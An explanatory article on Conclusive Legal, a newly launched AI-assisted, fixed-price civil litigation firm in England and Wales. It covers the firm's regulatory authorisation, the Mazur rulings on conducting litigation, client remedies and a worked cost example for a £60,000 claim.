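# Conclusive Legal and AI-assisted, fixed-price litigation in England and Wales

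## The firm, its launch and the courts it works in

Conclusive Legal is a small law firm that handles civil and commercial disputes in England and Wales, which are arguments over money, contracts and property rather than crime. It formally opened on 24 November 2026. Its founder says that AI writes the first draft of each document and a solicitor checks everything before it leaves the firm. Each stage of a standard claim has a fixed price. The legal trade calls a firm like this "AI-native", meaning that it was built from the start around AI doing much of the work, though the label has no legal force.

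The fullest account of the launch is Legal Futures' *AI-native litigation firm goes live after SRA approval* (2026), a trade news report that draws on the firm's website and an interview with the founder. It reports that the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which authorises and disciplines solicitors and their firms, has approved the firm, and that private investors, whom it does not name, back it. It also repeats the description "human first", which in practice means a call with a solicitor at the start of the work and a solicitor's check at the end.

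Dino (2026), in *Former Linklaters solicitor launches AI-assisted legal document review clinic*, presents the firm rather differently, mainly as a place where clients send documents they have written themselves, with or without AI, for a solicitor to correct and approve. The article appeared in the magazine Canadian Lawyer and relays a report in the Law Society Gazette. The two accounts are compatible, since each mentions both services. A client can hand over a whole claim, buy help with one piece of it (lawyers call this unbundling) or pay for a review.

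The founder, Jessica Fitzgerald, qualified in 2021 as a chartered legal executive, a lawyer who usually qualifies while working in a particular area of law, and in 2022 as a solicitor. Legal Futures reports that she spent 19 months as a litigation case manager at Linklaters, one of the "magic circle" of leading London firms, and then joined the central London firm CBG as a consultant solicitor. Dino's headline calls her a "former Linklaters solicitor", which describes her present qualification more accurately than her job there. Dino also credits her with 12 years of litigation experience, so most of it must predate her admission as a solicitor.

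Two other lawyers, both consultants, appear in the coverage. Gavin Renwick is a solicitor-advocate, a solicitor with an extra qualification to argue cases in the higher courts. Imran Ahmad specialises in property disputes, and Legal Futures calls him highly experienced. Fitzgerald said she was looking for more consultants and eventually wanted to hire employees, but if nobody else has joined, she, Renwick and Ahmad do all the checking.

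### The gap Fitzgerald wants to fill

Fitzgerald told Legal Futures that some people with legal problems ask an AI tool, which leaves them without the protection of a regulator or indemnity insurance if the answer is wrong. Others, she said, drop good claims because they expect an "open-ended" retainer, under which the lawyer's bill has no fixed total. She wants the firm to "bridge the gap" between AI tools and traditional firms.

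According to Dino, the firm also cites "government research" showing that businesses face an average of three legal issues a year and seek professional advice in only 25% of cases. Dino does not name the research, but the second figure matches a survey by the Legal Services Board (LSB), the public body that oversees the SRA and the other legal regulators. The LSB is independent of ministers, so "government" is a loose description.

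The Legal Services Board's *Small business legal needs* reports on a survey of businesses with fewer than 50 staff, conducted from July to September 2021. About 32% had met at least one legal issue in the previous 12 months, and 25% of those had used professional help. The survey covered 10,228 owners and managers, according to Legal Futures' *LSB urges Citizens Advice-style service for small businesses*.

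The 25% figure is five years old and is a share of businesses with a legal issue, not of legal issues. "Professional help" also includes accountants, who were the most common source at 22%, ahead of solicitors at 16%. Legal Futures reported that only 24% of the businesses seeking professional help used a regulated legal provider. Multiplying 25% by 24% gives about 6% of small businesses with a legal issue, a figure that serves Fitzgerald's purposes better than the 25% her firm quotes.

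The source of the "three issues a year" figure is less clear. The LSB's researchers estimated that 1.8 million businesses had 15.4 million issues, or more than eight per affected business. Averaged over all 5.46 million businesses in England and Wales, the total is 2.8 each, which someone may have rounded up. The average in the board's 2017 survey was two, according to Legal Futures' *Small businesses shy away from “pricey” solicitors when facing legal problems*. Crunch's *Failing to take care of legal issues costing UK's SMEs* describes another possible source, a YouGov survey in which businesses with under ten employees reported an average of three commercial legal issues a year. The figure deserves little weight until the firm names its source.

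On 9 November 2026, two weeks before the launch, Rose (2026), in *LSB*, reported the board's latest survey, of 10,352 businesses. It found that 36% had faced a legal issue, and 24% had sought independent advice about it. The LSB separates an "issue" from a "legal need", which exists only where the problem seems too serious for the business to resolve without professional help. 11% of businesses had a legal need, and only two in ten of those had it met. The ratio was the same in the 2021 estimates, in which 3% of businesses with an issue reported a met need and 12% an unmet one.

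The new survey also bears on the claim that people are turning to AI. About 6% of small businesses with an issue used a platform such as ChatGPT for it. Solicitors' firms advised roughly 4%, or 18% of those that took independent advice. On these numbers, more small businesses already take their problems to AI than to solicitors. The general public may be more willing still. Rose (2026), in *Many consumers willing to ask AI instead of a solicitor*, reported that four in ten adults would consider putting a legal question to AI instead, though they may not do so in practice.

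Evidence on price partly supports Fitzgerald. In the 2021 survey, 10% of small businesses thought lawyers were cost-effective, and almost one in five of those who paid for legal services used personal savings, according to the Legal Services Board's *New research reveals the legal struggles facing small businesses*. Paul Wilson, policy director at the Federation of Small Businesses, told the Law Society Gazette that the average dispute was worth £18,000 and cost £17,000 to resolve. An older analysis of LSB data, covered in Legal Futures' *LSB*, found that businesses which trusted lawyers to be open about fees were twice as likely to seek their advice. This correlation may arise because people who already use lawyers trust them more.

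Price is probably only part of the explanation, though. The LSB interprets the 2026 results as showing that most issues arise in ordinary trading and that owners first ask whether they can resolve them without help. A published price list does nothing for an owner who never thinks of the problem as a legal one, but it may help a good deal if the owner already has a claim in mind and wants to know whether it is worth bringing.

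### England and Wales, and the four tracks

Conclusive Legal can run court cases in England and Wales but not in Scotland or Northern Ireland, although Dino describes its launch as an event "in the UK". The UK has three separate legal systems. The SRA authorises solicitors in England and Wales only, and the court rules behind the firm's price list also apply only there. The government's legislation website marks *Part 26 Case Management—Preliminary Stage* (2023) "E+W". A Scottish company could use the firm for a claim that belongs in the English courts, but it would need a Scottish solicitor for a claim in a Scottish court.

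Under Part 26 of the Civil Procedure Rules, the code for civil cases, a judge allocates every defended claim to one of four tracks, which the Ministry of Justice lists in the published rules. The track determines how much procedure a case gets. The present version of Part 26 dates from 1 October 2023 (*The Civil Procedure Rules 1998*, 1998). The limits below combine LexisNexis' *Allocating and transferring proceedings* with DAC Beachcroft's *Fixed costs glossary*.

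| Track | Normal value of the claim | Expected length of trial |
|---|---|---|
| Small claims track | Up to £10,000 | A short, informal hearing |
| Fast track | Above £10,000 and up to £25,000 | No more than one day |
| Intermediate track | Above £25,000 and up to £100,000 | No more than three days |
| Multi-track | Above £100,000, or more complex | No standard limit |

A claim's value is only the starting point for deciding its track. Personal injury claims and disputes between landlords and tenants have different small claims limits, and a judge can send a complicated £40,000 case to the multi-track.

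According to Dino, the firm specialises in disputes worth up to £100,000, the upper limit of the intermediate track. Legal Futures reports that the firm's website lists a price for each stage of fast track and intermediate track cases, and that clients with multi-track claims get an individual fixed quote. The £100,000 figure therefore seems to describe the firm's usual work rather than a strict limit. Someone with a £150,000 claim would need an individual quote, as would someone with a smaller claim complex enough for the multi-track.

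### A £60,000 invoice, from first letter to trial

Suppose a furniture workshop, a small limited company, makes tables and chairs for a restaurant group, delivers them and invoices the group for £60,000. The group refuses to pay, saying the furniture is defective because the joints are working loose. The workshop blames rough handling. Both sides are companies, and the sum is in the middle of the range for the intermediate track.

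The workshop cannot go straight to court. A practice direction, an official supplement to the rules, sets out what the Ministry of Justice expects parties to do before issuing a claim, including considering settlement. The main step is the letter before claim, which LexLaw, quoting the direction, says should give the basis of the claim, a summary of the facts and what the claimant wants. The workshop's letter would cover the order, the delivery dates, the unpaid invoice and any interest. The restaurant group then has a reasonable time to answer, which Saunders Law's *How long do you have to respond to a letter before action* puts at 14 days for a straightforward claim and three months for a very complex one. A dispute over workmanship would fall somewhere between the two.

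The example is about furniture because a separate protocol for construction disputes could have applied if the workshop had been fitting out the restaurants. That protocol usually requires a meeting within 28 days of the response, according to JustClaim's *Pre-Action Protocol for Small Claims*.

If the letter fails, the workshop starts proceedings by sending the court a fee and a claim form, which names the parties and states the sum claimed. It also gives the court and the defendant particulars of claim, either with the form or shortly afterwards. These set out the facts and the legal basis of the claim, namely that the workshop had a contract with the group, performed it and has not been paid. The workshop may do all this itself. Anyone else who issues and runs the claim for it must be authorised or exempt, because the conduct of litigation is a reserved legal activity.

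The restaurant group normally has 14 days from receiving the particulars to file a defence, or 28 if it first acknowledges the claim. In its defence, it would say that the furniture was not of satisfactory quality and that it owes nothing, or less than £60,000. It could also counterclaim for the cost of replacements, but this example assumes that it only resists payment.

Next the court asks both sides to complete a directions questionnaire about how to manage the case. Under the Ministry of Justice's *Practice Direction 26*, the parties should consult one another over it and try to agree the directions, which are the court's instructions and deadlines. The judge then allocates the claim to the intermediate track and assigns it to one of four complexity bands, which affect costs. DAC Beachcroft (2023) describe the procedure from there as a hybrid, in which the court manages the case more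 closely than on the fast track but still tends to give standard directions.

Disclosure is the first large task on the timetable. Each side has to reveal the relevant documents it holds, including those that damage its own case. These might be the workshop's emails about a late change of glue, or a restaurant manager's message about staff standing on the chairs. Much of this work falls on the client, because only the client knows where the documents are.

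The workshop then needs two witness statements, one from the director who agreed the order and one from the joiner who supervised the work. Each gives that person's own account and ends with a signed statement that it is true. The parties also need an expert, since neither the director nor the judge can tell from a photograph why a joint failed. The court has to give permission for expert evidence and may tell the two sides to share one expert, whose duty is to the court, whoever pays. The expert's report could well decide this dispute, so both sides would have good reason to reopen settlement talks when it arrives.

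If the parties do not settle, they complete a pre-trial checklist, the court confirms a trial date, and a judge sitting without a jury hears the witnesses over at most three days.

Up to this point a solicitor can do nearly all the legal work, including advising on the strength of the claim, drafting the letter and the court documents, and keeping to the timetable. At trial someone has to question the restaurant group's witnesses and argue the law. Traditionally the solicitor hires a barrister, a specialist advocate, to do this and sometimes to draft the particulars of claim. Dino reports that Conclusive Legal's clients could have either an outside barrister or the firm's own solicitor-advocate. The workshop's case does not strictly need a solicitor-advocate's extra qualification, because money claims of £100,000 or less start in the County Court, where any solicitor may speak for a client.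 A client choosing between the two would do better to ask how many contested trials the advocate has handled, and how many of them depended on expert evidence.

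## Checking the firm's authorisation and what it protects

The published evidence that the SRA has approved Conclusive Legal consists of two reporters' statements. Neither Legal Futures nor Dino gives the firm's SRA number or quotes the regulator. A client should confirm the approval before paying anything, using the SRA's *Solicitors Register*, an online database of the firms and people the SRA regulates.

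### The register, the solicitors and the insurer

The best way to search the register is by SRA number, because the company behind a law firm may have a different name from the brand. The firm must print the number on its letterhead and emails, and its website must carry the SRA's clickable logo, which leads to a page confirming the firm's status. Fraudsters sometimes copy the names of real firms, so typing the register's address is safer than following a link in an email.

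Web searches for Conclusive Legal's name in early December 2026 found neither a register entry nor a company record. This is weak evidence of a problem, because search engines may not index the register well, the firm may trade under a name other than its company's, and the SRA can withhold an entry in exceptional cases, such as a serious risk of harm. Still, the results mean the client has to check the firm's authorisation and cannot rely on anyone having already done so.

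If the entry is labelled "SRA-regulated firm", the firm must follow the SRA's rules and may provide what the SRA calls "all legal services". The exception is notarial work, which solicitors' firms do not get permission to do, according to LexisNexis' *Authorisation & approval*, but few people with a civil claim will need any. If "Conditions apply" follows the label, the SRA has restricted what the firm may do, and the client can read the restrictions under disciplinary decisions in the firm's record.

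The register also lists some organisations as "Not an SRA-regulated firm", because solicitors own them or work there. A listing therefore does not by itself show that the SRA regulates the firm. The SRA has told solicitors in such businesses to explain to clients which services the solicitor provides, which other people provide and how the protections differ, according to Legal Futures' *Unregulated firms employing solicitors “must be clear with clients”*.

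The company named in the contract should be the one on the register. The Global Legal Post's *SRA authorises new AI-powered law firm LawFairy* describes an immigration service made up of two companies. The SRA regulates LawFairy Services, which delivers the legal help, but not LawFairy Ltd, which develops and licenses the technology. Conclusive says it has its own technology too, but neither report identifies the company that owns it.

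That gap also affects what kind of licence the firm needs. Under the Legal Services Act 2007, the main statute on who may provide legal services, a firm needs a licence as an alternative business structure (ABS) if a non-lawyer helps to manage it or holds any shares or voting rights in it. Legal Futures does not describe the terms on which private investors back Conclusive. If they are non-lawyers with shares in the law firm, it needs an ABS licence. If they have only lent it money or invested in a separate technology company, it may not. The register entry should show whether the firm is licensed as an ABS. An ABS follows the same professional rules and buys the same minimum insurance as any other firm, so a client loses nothing by using one, but anyone instructing Conclusive may reasonably want to know who owns it.

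The register also shows whether someone is a solicitor and where they work, so a client can look up Fitzgerald, Renwick and Ahmad. The last two are consultants and may also work elsewhere. It is worth asking the firm to name, in writing, the solicitor who will check the documents and the one responsible for the case, since they may be different people.

SRA rules also require every firm to have a lawyer with at least three years in practice supervising its work, a test Fitzgerald appears to meet, and to appoint compliance officers for its legal work and its finances. In a firm this small, the founder may well hold both posts, which would leave her largely checking her own compliance. The SRA had planned new rules to separate compliance posts from roles that let one person take decisions alone, but on 22 October 2026 it announced a pause "to take stock", according to its *Latest news releases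 and statements*. The rules might not have applied to so small a firm anyway.

Every SRA-regulated firm must have professional indemnity insurance, which compensates clients for losses caused by the firm's mistakes. The long-standing minimum cover is £3 million per claim for companies and limited liability partnerships, and £2 million for sole practices and ordinary partnerships. Either would cover the furniture workshop's £60,000 invoice. The client should ask for the insurer's name, which the firm has to supply, and for confirmation that the policy covers document reviews and work by consultants as well as full cases.

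### What the SRA asks of a firm that relies on AI

When someone applies to open a law firm, the SRA considers who will own and manage it, who will supervise the work and how the firm will comply with the rules. It can refuse the application or attach conditions. It has no separate licence for firms that rely on AI. A spokesperson said the SRA authorised LawFairy in February 2026 "in the same way we authorise any law firm" (Thomas, 2026, *Future of law*).

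The fullest public account of such an approval concerns Garfield.Law, a debt-recovery service for claims of up to £10,000. In spring 2025 it became the first AI-driven firm authorised by the SRA. Its co-founder Philip Young called the process "very exhaustive". Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* reports that it took eight months and covered the product, the people involved and the risks.

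The SRA's published outline of its checks says it asked for reassurance that Garfield had suitable processes to check the quality of work, keep clients' information confidential and avoid conflicts of interest. Every law firm has these duties, but AI makes some of them harder to perform. For instance, confidential papers may pass through an outside company's model, and a system that accepts clients automatically needs a reliable way to check whether the firm already acts for their opponent.

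Under other terms, Garfield's system cannot propose case law, which the SRA regards as a high-risk area for hallucination (an AI model presenting false content as fact), and it can take each step only with the client's approval. Garfield also agreed to closer oversight of claims in its first months. Young told Legal Futures that he was reading all the documents the system generated, and would move to sampling them according to risk once he was confident of their quality. Named solicitors remain responsible for all the system's output and, in the SRA's words, "for anything that goes wrong".

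Nobody has published a similar account for Conclusive. The SRA may have asked the firm the same questions, or treated it as an ordinary small firm with unusually good software. There are at least two reasons to expect its authorisation to have differed from Garfield's. Fitzgerald told Legal Futures that her system draws on a store of trusted sources and "authorities", lawyers' term for cases and statutes, so it probably handles case law, which Garfield's system is not allowed to propose. She also promises that a solicitor will check everything, whereas Garfield always planned to stop reading every document.

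The type of work also differs. Daniel Lundqvist, an officer of the International Bar Association's technology law committee, told Thomas that the SRA permits AI-led delivery only in "narrow, standardised areas of law". A contested £60,000 claim about loose joints, with witnesses and an expert, is neither narrow nor standardised. If Lundqvist is right, the approval of Conclusive makes sense only if solicitors lead the work and the AI assists them. A client could ask the firm whether the SRA attached any conditions, whether the system suggests cases, and whether the client will see each document before it goes out.

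### Who conducts the litigation when software drafts

Anyone may do most kinds of legal work. An accountant or a software company may lawfully advise the workshop about its unpaid invoice and charge for it. The Legal Services Act reserves only six kinds of work to authorised or exempt people, including speaking for someone else in court and conducting litigation. Doing reserved work without being entitled to is a criminal offence.

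The High Court's decision in *Mazur v Charles Russell Speechlys* in September 2025 made the boundary between supporting litigation and conducting it an urgent question for law firms. The case arose from a claim for unpaid legal fees, in which a senior law firm employee who was not an authorised solicitor had done much of the litigation work. The High Court held that supervision by a solicitor did not amount to authorisation, as the Law Gazette explains. The employee could support a solicitor who was conducting the litigation, but could not conduct it under the solicitor's supervision. The SRA and the Law Society, the solicitors' professional body, had both argued for that distinction.

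On 31 March 2026 three appeal judges rejected it, for reasons set out in the Court of Appeal's summary for the public and the media, *CILEX and others v. Mazur and others* (2026). The "conduct of litigation" is a set of tasks, and to "carry on" those tasks means to direct, control and take responsibility for them. A solicitor may therefore give any of the tasks to an unauthorised colleague and still carry on the litigation, provided that the supervision is real. Some steps need a solicitor's approval in advance, while for routine work it may be enough to hold regular meetings and check a sample of the colleague's work.

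The judges did not attempt a complete definition of the tasks, but they described the clearest of them as formal steps, such as issuing a claim form and serving documents. The parties more or less agreed on a list of work that probably falls outside the definition:

- work before proceedings start
- legal advice about the proceedings
- letters to the opponent
- gathering evidence
- dealing with experts and barristers
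- signing a statement of truth on a statement of case, or other documents that the court rules let a legal representative sign

Nobody argued against the list, so it carries less weight than the rest of the ruling. If the list is right, an unregulated business could lawfully sell much of what Conclusive offers, including the letter before claim, and Conclusive would need its authorisation mainly for the formal steps.

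The case was about human employees, but after the High Court's ruling the Law Society asked the SRA for urgent advice on what it meant for AI, according to Legal Futures' *Law Society calls for urgent SRA advice on impact of Mazur on AI*. Young thought it meant nothing for Garfield, arguing in Legal Futures' *Pioneering AI law firm untroubled by impact of Mazur* that his software was "not a person within the meaning of the Legal Services Act" and so could not conduct litigation. He is surely right that nobody could prosecute a program, but his argument does not identify who is conducting the litigation. The appeal ruling offers a way to identify that person, by looking for whoever directs the work and takes responsibility for it.

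If the workshop handed its whole claim to Conclusive, the AI would, according to Fitzgerald, draft the particulars of claim, and a solicitor would correct them, decide that they were ready and have the claim issued. That solicitor would be carrying on the litigation. It should make no legal difference whether the first draft came from software, a trainee or a template.

The answer could change if the solicitor approved drafts without reading them while an unqualified assistant decided what to claim and when to settle. LexisNexis (2026) reports that Lady Justice Andrews, one of the appeal judges, warned that an offence still occurs where an unauthorised person is actually running the litigation and not acting for an authorised person.

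The SRA (2026) published new supervision guidance on 12 June to reflect the Mazur ruling. Legal Futures' *SRA rewrites supervision guidance after Mazur ruling* reports that the guidance grew from nine pages to 24 and now includes examples. In one, a solicitor with their own caseload supervises ten paralegals and reviews their work every few months, which the SRA would not accept as effective supervision. Under the guidance, an authorised individual must also remain accountable for AI tools. Firms should record why they set up their supervision as they did, so they can justify it later.

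On this reading of the law, Conclusive promises more than it has to, because a firm may check only a sample of routine work. The promise is valuable, but it comes from the founder, and nothing published suggests that the SRA made it a condition. A client who relies on it should ask the firm to include it in the engagement letter, the contract between client and firm, so that breaking it would be a breach of contract.

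If the workshop instead runs the case itself and only pays Conclusive to review its documents, the workshop is conducting its own litigation, as every litigant in person may, and the firm is responsible for the quality of its review. A litigant in person cannot delegate the conduct of the case to someone unauthorised, a point the Court of Appeal drew from two earlier cases, *Ndole* and *Baxter*. An unregulated AI company could therefore draft the workshop's letter, but it would run a serious legal risk if it also took charge of issuing and serving the claim. It might be acting lawfully if its part was purely mechanical, like a postal worker's in delivering an envelope, but a court would decide that on the facts.

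### If something goes wrong

For most clients, the main benefit of using a regulated firm is the help available after a mistake. The SRA's rules cover all the legal work of a firm it regulates, including advice and letters that an unregulated business could lawfully sell. The SRA's *For the public* has guides to the insurance and the compensation fund, where clients can check whether the limits below are still current.

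| Problem | Where the client can turn | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| A solicitor misses a deadline and the claim fails | A negligence claim, which the firm's insurer would normally pay | The client has to prove fault and loss |
| The service is slow or the bill is unfair | The Legal Ombudsman, a free complaints service | Up to £50,000 in compensation, and only for individuals and very small organisations |
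| Someone at the firm steals the client's money | The SRA's compensation fund | Discretionary, and normally no more than £500,000 |
| A solicitor lies or breaks the professional rules | A report to the SRA | Can lead to discipline but not to damages |

Even though the firm must carry insurance, the workshop could recover for an error in an AI draft only by showing that the firm fell below the standard of a reasonably competent solicitor and that the workshop lost money as a result. If the workshop lost the chance to bring a claim, a court would normally value that chance. If it had a 60% prospect of recovering its £60,000 when the firm let the deadline pass, it might recover about £36,000, with adjustments for the legal costs on each side. An unregulated provider might be just as liable, but it has no duty to the SRA to carry insurance, and a judgment against an uninsured company with no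 assets may be worthless.

The Legal Ombudsman is cheaper and simpler, but many of the businesses Conclusive wants as clients cannot use it. A company qualifies only if it is a "micro-enterprise", which means it has fewer than ten staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €2 million. The client has to complain to the firm first and give it up to eight weeks to respond. The ombudsman normally expects to receive the complaint within a year of the problem.

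The compensation fund mainly covers dishonesty and missing money, so it is of little use to someone whose solicitor drafted a weak claim. It can also help where a firm should have had insurance but did not. Businesses with a turnover of £2 million or more are generally ineligible, and nobody has a right to a payment.

Sönke Lund, a lawyer who chairs a working group on AI at the International Bar Association, questioned in Thomas's article whether complaints systems are ready for disputes in which "no individual lawyer exercised judgement". Such disputes are difficult because negligence claims and professional discipline both tend to begin with what a particular lawyer did. Conclusive should be easier to hold to account than a technology-only service, because a solicitor checks each document. The firm could help clients with complaints by recording who made each check and what they changed.

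Legal professional privilege also protects clients, by allowing them to keep confidential exchanges with a lawyer from the opponent and the court. The Supreme Court decided in 2013, in a case about tax advice from accountants, that privilege for legal advice does not extend to advisers who are not lawyers. That privilege would presumably not cover advice from an AI service with no lawyers behind it.

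Suppose the workshop's director is worried about the late change of glue and asks a public chatbot whether it could have weakened the joints. The conversation is a document, so the restaurant group may be entitled to see it at the disclosure stage. The director might be able to withhold it under a separate rule that protects confidential communications made mainly for actual or expected litigation, but would first have to show that the rule applies. If the director instead asked a solicitor the same question in confidence, as part of getting legal advice, it would be privileged from the start. Privilege depends on confidentiality, so a client should also ask which AI supplier receives the papers, whether it keeps them and who can read them.

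### How much the approval proves

Authorisation gives a firm permission to practise and brings it under the SRA's rules, but does not certify that its documents are accurate. Even with Garfield, the SRA described checks on processes and risk management but published no error rate or test result. It has published nothing comparable about Conclusive. Fitzgerald says Conclusive constantly updates its document engine, which is built on another company's AI model. By the time a client's case reaches trial, both may have changed a good deal since the SRA considered the application.

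The approval would mean more if the SRA reliably noticed problems at authorised firms, but its recent record is poor. PM Law, a Sheffield-based group of 12 connected law firms, shut down suddenly at the start of February 2026. The SRA then intervened in 11 of them, taking control of their files and clients' money. It suspects a fraud of around £40 million. *SRA review lays bare missed opportunities to act earlier on PM Law* (Rose, 2026) reports that the compensation fund is expected to pay former clients £30 million.

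The SRA commissioned the London office of the American law firm Jenner & Block to find out what had happened. The reviewers concluded that the SRA had enough information to act long before the collapse but never put it together. Between January 2023 and February 2026, the SRA carried out two forensic investigations of firms in the group, an anti-money-laundering inspection and a visit about compliance officers. It rated PM Law "high risk" in August 2024. Yet nobody told the officer who carried out the 2025 investigation about the one in 2023, and no executive or board member knew of the risk until the group had collapsed. A review of the earlier failure of SSB Group had criticised the SRA for much the same thing.

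The SRA has also rejected reports from members of the public without investigating them, according to a charity for litigants in person. In October 2026 the charity threatened to challenge this by judicial review, in which a court decides whether a public body acted lawfully (Legal Futures, *Charity eyes judicial review over SRA’s approach to complaints*, 2026). The threat does not prove that the complaint is justified, but a client of any firm cannot be sure that a report to the SRA will lead to an inquiry.

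An obvious remedy is for the SRA to check firms before anyone complains, and parts of its programme for 2026 move in that direction. In its June newsletter, the SRA (2026) said it would apply for new rules to protect client money, and asked for views on its business plan and on how it makes sure solicitors stay competent. Legal Futures' *SRA supervision and AI* (2026) predicts that firms using AI will face closer scrutiny of whether they can demonstrate control over the systems that deliver their services. A firm that can produce its drafts, corrections and approvals would be well placed to demonstrate that control.

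The SRA had already visited PM Law repeatedly, so more visits alone would not have been enough. The regulator failed to share information internally, and new rules for law firms will not fix that. The decision by its chief executive, Sarah Rapson, to commission and publish the review gives some reason for optimism, since the Legal Services Board had to commission the reviews after the failures of SSB and another firm, Axiom Ince. But the pause in the plan to separate compliance roles is a step back, at least for now, and it will take time to see whether the SRA's teams have begun to share what they know.

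PM Law is an imperfect guide to the risks of a firm like Conclusive, because it was a large, complicated group and the suspected wrongdoing was fraud, not bad drafting. A small firm with three lawyers is much easier to supervise, although a new firm with no history of complaints may also attract less attention. Neither Legal Futures nor Dino reports whether Conclusive holds money for its clients. A client can ask, and can limit the risk by paying for one stage at a time and having any settlement paid directly into their bank account.

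## Working out what a case will cost

Conclusive's reported prices are low for contested litigation, but they cover only the firm's own work. The client also pays court fees and, usually, a barrister and an expert. A client who loses must also pay much of the other side's legal bill. In the furniture workshop's £60,000 claim, Conclusive's fee would be only about a fifth of what the workshop could lose at trial.

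### The reported prices

Legal Futures reported nearly all the prices below at the launch. The £595 starting price for court and pre-action documents comes from Dino.

| Service | Price | What the client gets |
|---|---|---|
| Letter before claim | £795 (fast track) or £1,195 (intermediate track) | The letter and a 30-minute call |
| Starter pack | £2,750 (fast track) or £3,950 (intermediate track) | Letter before claim, two follow-up letters, claim form, particulars of claim and two 90-minute strategy calls with a solicitor |
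| Typical intermediate track case to trial | £12,265 | The firm's work on a case with two witness statements and an expert; the barrister, court fees and other disbursements are extra |
| Multi-track case | Individual fixed quote | Depends on the case |
| Document review | £295 for up to 10 pages, then £100 for every further five | A solicitor's review within one working day and a 15-minute call |
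| Review of a court or pre-action document | From £595 | A solicitor's review and a 15-minute call |
| Same-day return of a review | £100 extra | |

A client who expects to sue on the intermediate track would pay £2,755 more for the starter pack than for the letter alone. If the £12,265 includes the work in the pack, the remaining £8,315 covers everything from the defence to the trial. Legal Futures does not break that sum down, so a client should get the price of each later stage before starting.

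Neither Legal Futures nor Dino states whether the prices include VAT, which would add 20%. Under the SRA's *Transparency in price and service*, a firm that has to publish prices must state whether they include VAT and what each price covers, so Conclusive's website should have this information. If VAT is extra, £12,265 becomes £14,718. A VAT-registered business can usually reclaim the VAT, but a private individual cannot. The calculations that follow leave VAT out.

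The price of a review depends on the number of pages. For a 32-page contract, the first 10 pages cost £295. The other 22 cost £500, at £100 per block of five pages, if the firm charges for a part-block as a whole one. The review then costs £795, or £895 with same-day return. A 32-page witness statement would probably cost more because it is a court document. If the £595 price also covers 10 pages, and the firm charges the same for extra pages, the total would be £1,095.

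### The workshop's own spending

The biggest court fee is due at the start. For a money claim above £10,000 and up to £200,000, the claimant pays 5% of the claim's value, according to the government's guide *Civil court fees (EX50)*. The fee on a £60,000 claim is therefore £3,000. The value includes interest, so £4,000 of interest on the late invoice would add £200. The workshop later pays a hearing fee of £1,334, unless the case settles before that fee is due. If the case settles after the due date, the workshop cannot get the fee back. If it misses the payment, the court strikes out the claim.

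The guide dates from July 2025, but both fees appear to be current. Many court fees rose on 13 July 2026, as Peak Costs' *Court Fee Increase from 13 July 2026* (2026) confirms, but neither of these two fees is on the list of increases in the Ministry of Justice's *Court and tribunal fees*. Fees for applications during a case did rise slightly, with one made on notice to the other side now usually costing £321, up from £313.

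The barrister's fee is harder to predict. Tees Law's *Pricing*, another firm's price list, gives £2,500 to £10,000 for a barrister's first day at a final hearing and £650 to £3,000 for each further day. Those figures are for employment tribunals, but a short trial in the County Court involves similar work. At £3,500 for the first day and £1,500 for the second, a barrister would cost £5,000 for a two-day trial. An expert might charge £3,000 to inspect a few dozen chairs and write a report, but that is a guess, and the workshop would need a quote.

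| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Conclusive's fee | £12,265 |
| Court issue fee | £3,000 |
| Court hearing fee | £1,334 |
| Barrister for a two-day trial (assumed) | £5,000 |
| Expert (assumed) | £3,000 |
| Total | £24,599 |

The fixed price therefore covers only half of the workshop's spending. Renwick, the firm's solicitor-advocate, might charge less than a barrister to argue the case, but neither Legal Futures nor Dino gives a price for his advocacy.

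### What the loser pays the winner

The losing side in a civil case normally pays towards the winner's legal costs, although the judge can decide otherwise. In October 2023 the government extended fixed recoverable costs to most civil claims worth up to £100,000. The Ministry of Justice publishes these set sums in tables. The amount depends on the track, the stage at which the case ends, the money at stake and the complexity band.

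Radcliffe Chambers' *Fixed Costs Slides* (2023) quotes the definitions of the four intermediate track bands. The right-hand column applies the current tables to a £60,000 claim that the claimant wins in full at trial. It allows for one day of advocacy in band 1 and two days in the others.

| Band | Normal type of case | Fixed costs on £60,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only one issue in dispute and a trial of no more than one day, including defended debt claims | £19,116 |
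| 2 | A less complex claim with more than one issue in dispute | £34,918 |
| 3 | A more complex claim with more than one issue, unsuitable for band 2 | £37,808 |
| 4 | A claim unsuitable for bands 1 to 3 | £52,120 |

Band 2 seems a better fit than band 1. The judge would have to decide why the joints failed, and perhaps how much the defects reduced the furniture's value. With two witnesses for the workshop alone, plus an expert, the trial could easily run into a second day. Either side could still argue for band 1, since an unpaid invoice is a debt.

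In band 2 the workshop would recover £29,550 for work up to the trial, which is £17,550 plus 20% of the £60,000. Advocacy adds £3,613 for the first day and £1,755 for the second, bringing the total to £34,918. The workshop could also claim reasonable disbursements, including the £4,334 in court fees and the £3,000 for the expert. It could not claim the barrister's trial fee, since the advocacy sums pay for that work. Altogether it would recover £42,252.

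The workshop would have paid Conclusive and the barrister £17,265 and received £34,918 towards their work. Under the Ministry of Justice's *PART 45*, the section of the court rules on fixed costs, a judge may award "neither more nor less" than the sum in the table. On a literal reading, a client whose lawyers charge less than that sum keeps the difference, which in this case is £17,653.

A client should not rely on that money. The indemnity principle, an older principle of costs law, normally prevents a winner from recovering more than it owes its own lawyer. The High Court decided in 2006 that the principle did not apply to an earlier fixed-costs scheme for road accidents, and the wording of the present rule suggests that it does not apply now either. But an opponent who learned what Conclusive charges would have good reason to argue that it does. The engagement letter might also give any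 surplus to the firm, so the client should ask who keeps it.

If the workshop lost, it would owe the restaurant group costs from the same table, with the percentage applied to the full £60,000 claimed. The group would get £898 less than the workshop would have, because the claimant normally prepares the trial bundle, the file of documents for the judge. That leaves £34,020, and adding £3,000 for the group's own expert makes £37,020. The group's solicitors might have charged it twice as much, but the workshop would not normally have to pay the rest.

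Several rules can change these amounts:

- A judge can raise or cut the fixed costs by half if one side behaved unreasonably, which means that its conduct has no reasonable explanation. For the workshop as loser, the increase would be £17,010.
- A winner who lives or does business in London, or certain places nearby, and uses a lawyer who practises there gets an extra 12.5%. A London restaurant group could claim about £4,250 more.
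- If the sides hold a mediation, the winner can add £1,239, plus £1,755 in band 2 if a specialist lawyer such as a barrister attended.
- In exceptional circumstances a judge can award more than the fixed sum. A clause about legal costs in the contract of sale may also displace the tables.
- A party who runs its own case for any part of a stage can recover no more than two-thirds of the fixed costs for that stage.

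The two-thirds limit affects anyone who buys single documents from Conclusive. If the workshop ran the whole case itself and paid only for reviews, it could recover at most about £23,300 in fixed costs, but would still owe the full amount if it lost.

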